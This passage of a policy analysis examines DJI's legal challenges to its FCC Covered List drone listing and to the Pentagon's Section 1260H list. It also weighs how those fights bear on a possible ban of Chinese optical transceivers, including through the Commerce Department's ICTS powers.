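DJI's challenge is the closest test so far of a listing based on where products are made. DJI petitioned the FCC to reconsider the drone entry on 21 January 2026 and sued in the Ninth Circuit appeals court on 20 February.

In its *Petitioners' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), DJI estimates that the listing could cost it more than $1.5 billion in 2026. About $860 million of that would come from 25 new models it could not sell, and the other $700 million from 14 products whose approvals the FCC set aside because it had granted them in the 30 days before the listing. Transceiver makers that rush to certify new models just before a ban could also lose those approvals.

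DJI argues that the listing exceeds the FCC's authority and violates the company's constitutional rights, and that the security finding did not analyze any of its products. The FCC's March reply, *Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), argues that DJI sued too early. The motion does not defend the listing on its merits.

The FCC was still considering DJI's petition in June. DJI had submitted a security assessment of two of its drone systems, and the FCC's *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology Co* (2026) invited comments on it until 28 August. DroneLife (2026) reported that the listing was still in force in mid-August.

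Even a final ruling might not settle the law for transceivers. Congress named DJI and Autel in the 2024 defense law that required a security finding on their equipment, but no similar law names a transceiver maker for the Covered List. The drone entry relies on the defense law as well as the Secure Networks Act, so a court could uphold DJI's listing under the defense law without deciding whether the FCC can list other products by location.

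DJI has had more success against the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that on 14 August the D.C. Circuit told a lower court to reconsider the September 2025 decision that had kept DJI on the list. The appeals court found that the lower court should not have relied only on the unclassified record, and noted that the Pentagon had given no public reason for believing DJI contributes to China's defense industry. DJI remains on the list for now, and the classified record may support the Pentagon. But the ruling could help Innolight if it challenges its own designation in court.

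### Why a court challenge would be slow

The FCC's security bureau, not its commissioners, adds equipment to the Covered List, so a company must ask the full Commission to review the decision before going to court. The FCC also argues that a decision is not final while a request for reconsideration is pending, and that DJI's own petition to the agency therefore blocks its lawsuit.

The Commission has no deadline for ruling on such requests, as the law firm Wiley points out in *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*. Meanwhile, the listing stays in force. DJI argues that the FCC could use this to avoid judicial review forever. It also argues that if the bureau's decision does not count as the Commission's, the listing itself is invalid, because the law requires "the Commission" to place equipment on the list.

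DJI proposed that the Ninth Circuit pause the case for six months so the FCC could act. The FCC opposed the pause, arguing that a premature lawsuit remains invalid and DJI would have to file a new one later. Past rulings favor the FCC, since courts have repeatedly dismissed challenges to staff decisions that the commissioners had not reviewed. A transceiver maker that sued immediately would probably face the same difficulty.

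Goel and colleagues note that companies generally can't raise arguments before the Commission that the bureau had no chance to consider. Because the bureau lists equipment without asking for comments, a company may have to petition the bureau and then the Commission before it can go to court.

If the commissioners themselves voted on a transceiver rule, a company could challenge it directly in an appeals court within 60 days, but the court might not rule quickly. The 2024 Hikvision decision came more than 16 months after the order it reviewed, long enough for hyperscalers to redesign their networks around other suppliers.

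### The Commerce Department's alternative

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019, lets the Commerce Department restrict transactions in information and communications technology designed, made or supplied by companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The department can block individual transactions or prohibit a whole class of them.

Commerce's power fits a ban on Chinese transceivers better than the FCC's does. Commerce would not need to show that a module is essential to broadband or that it requires an equipment authorization. It could cover Innolight's modules from Thailand because of who owns the factory, without covering those from Coherent's Asian factories. It could also restrict existing models without first creating a way to withdraw their FCC approvals. Commerce would still have to find that the transactions pose an undue or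 unacceptable risk.

The Commerce Department's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 included a rule on networking equipment in data centers, according to Morgan Lewis's *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026). The department had also been preparing rules on drones and home routers, both of which the FCC has since added to its Covered List. The law firm sees the administration shifting from using Commerce's powers to using the Covered List.

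Speed is one likely reason. Commerce's rule on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars took more than ten months, from the first request for comments in March 2024 to the final version in January 2025. Adding entries to the Covered List is much faster. But Commerce can also act quickly, and it planned the data center measure as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented.

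The government could also combine the two powers, because a Commerce finding under the executive order is one of the four kinds that can support a Covered List entry. Commerce could find that transceivers from Chinese-controlled companies pose an unacceptable risk, and the FCC could then list those companies' modules. The FCC can choose to invite public comment first, as it did in May 2025 on a Commerce finding about connected cars.

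A Commerce rule on Chinese transceivers would avoid the dispute over listing equipment by where it is made and the uncertainty about whether modules need authorization. Commerce shelved its earlier curbs after the trade truce, so the main obstacle to such a rule seems to be diplomatic rather than legal.
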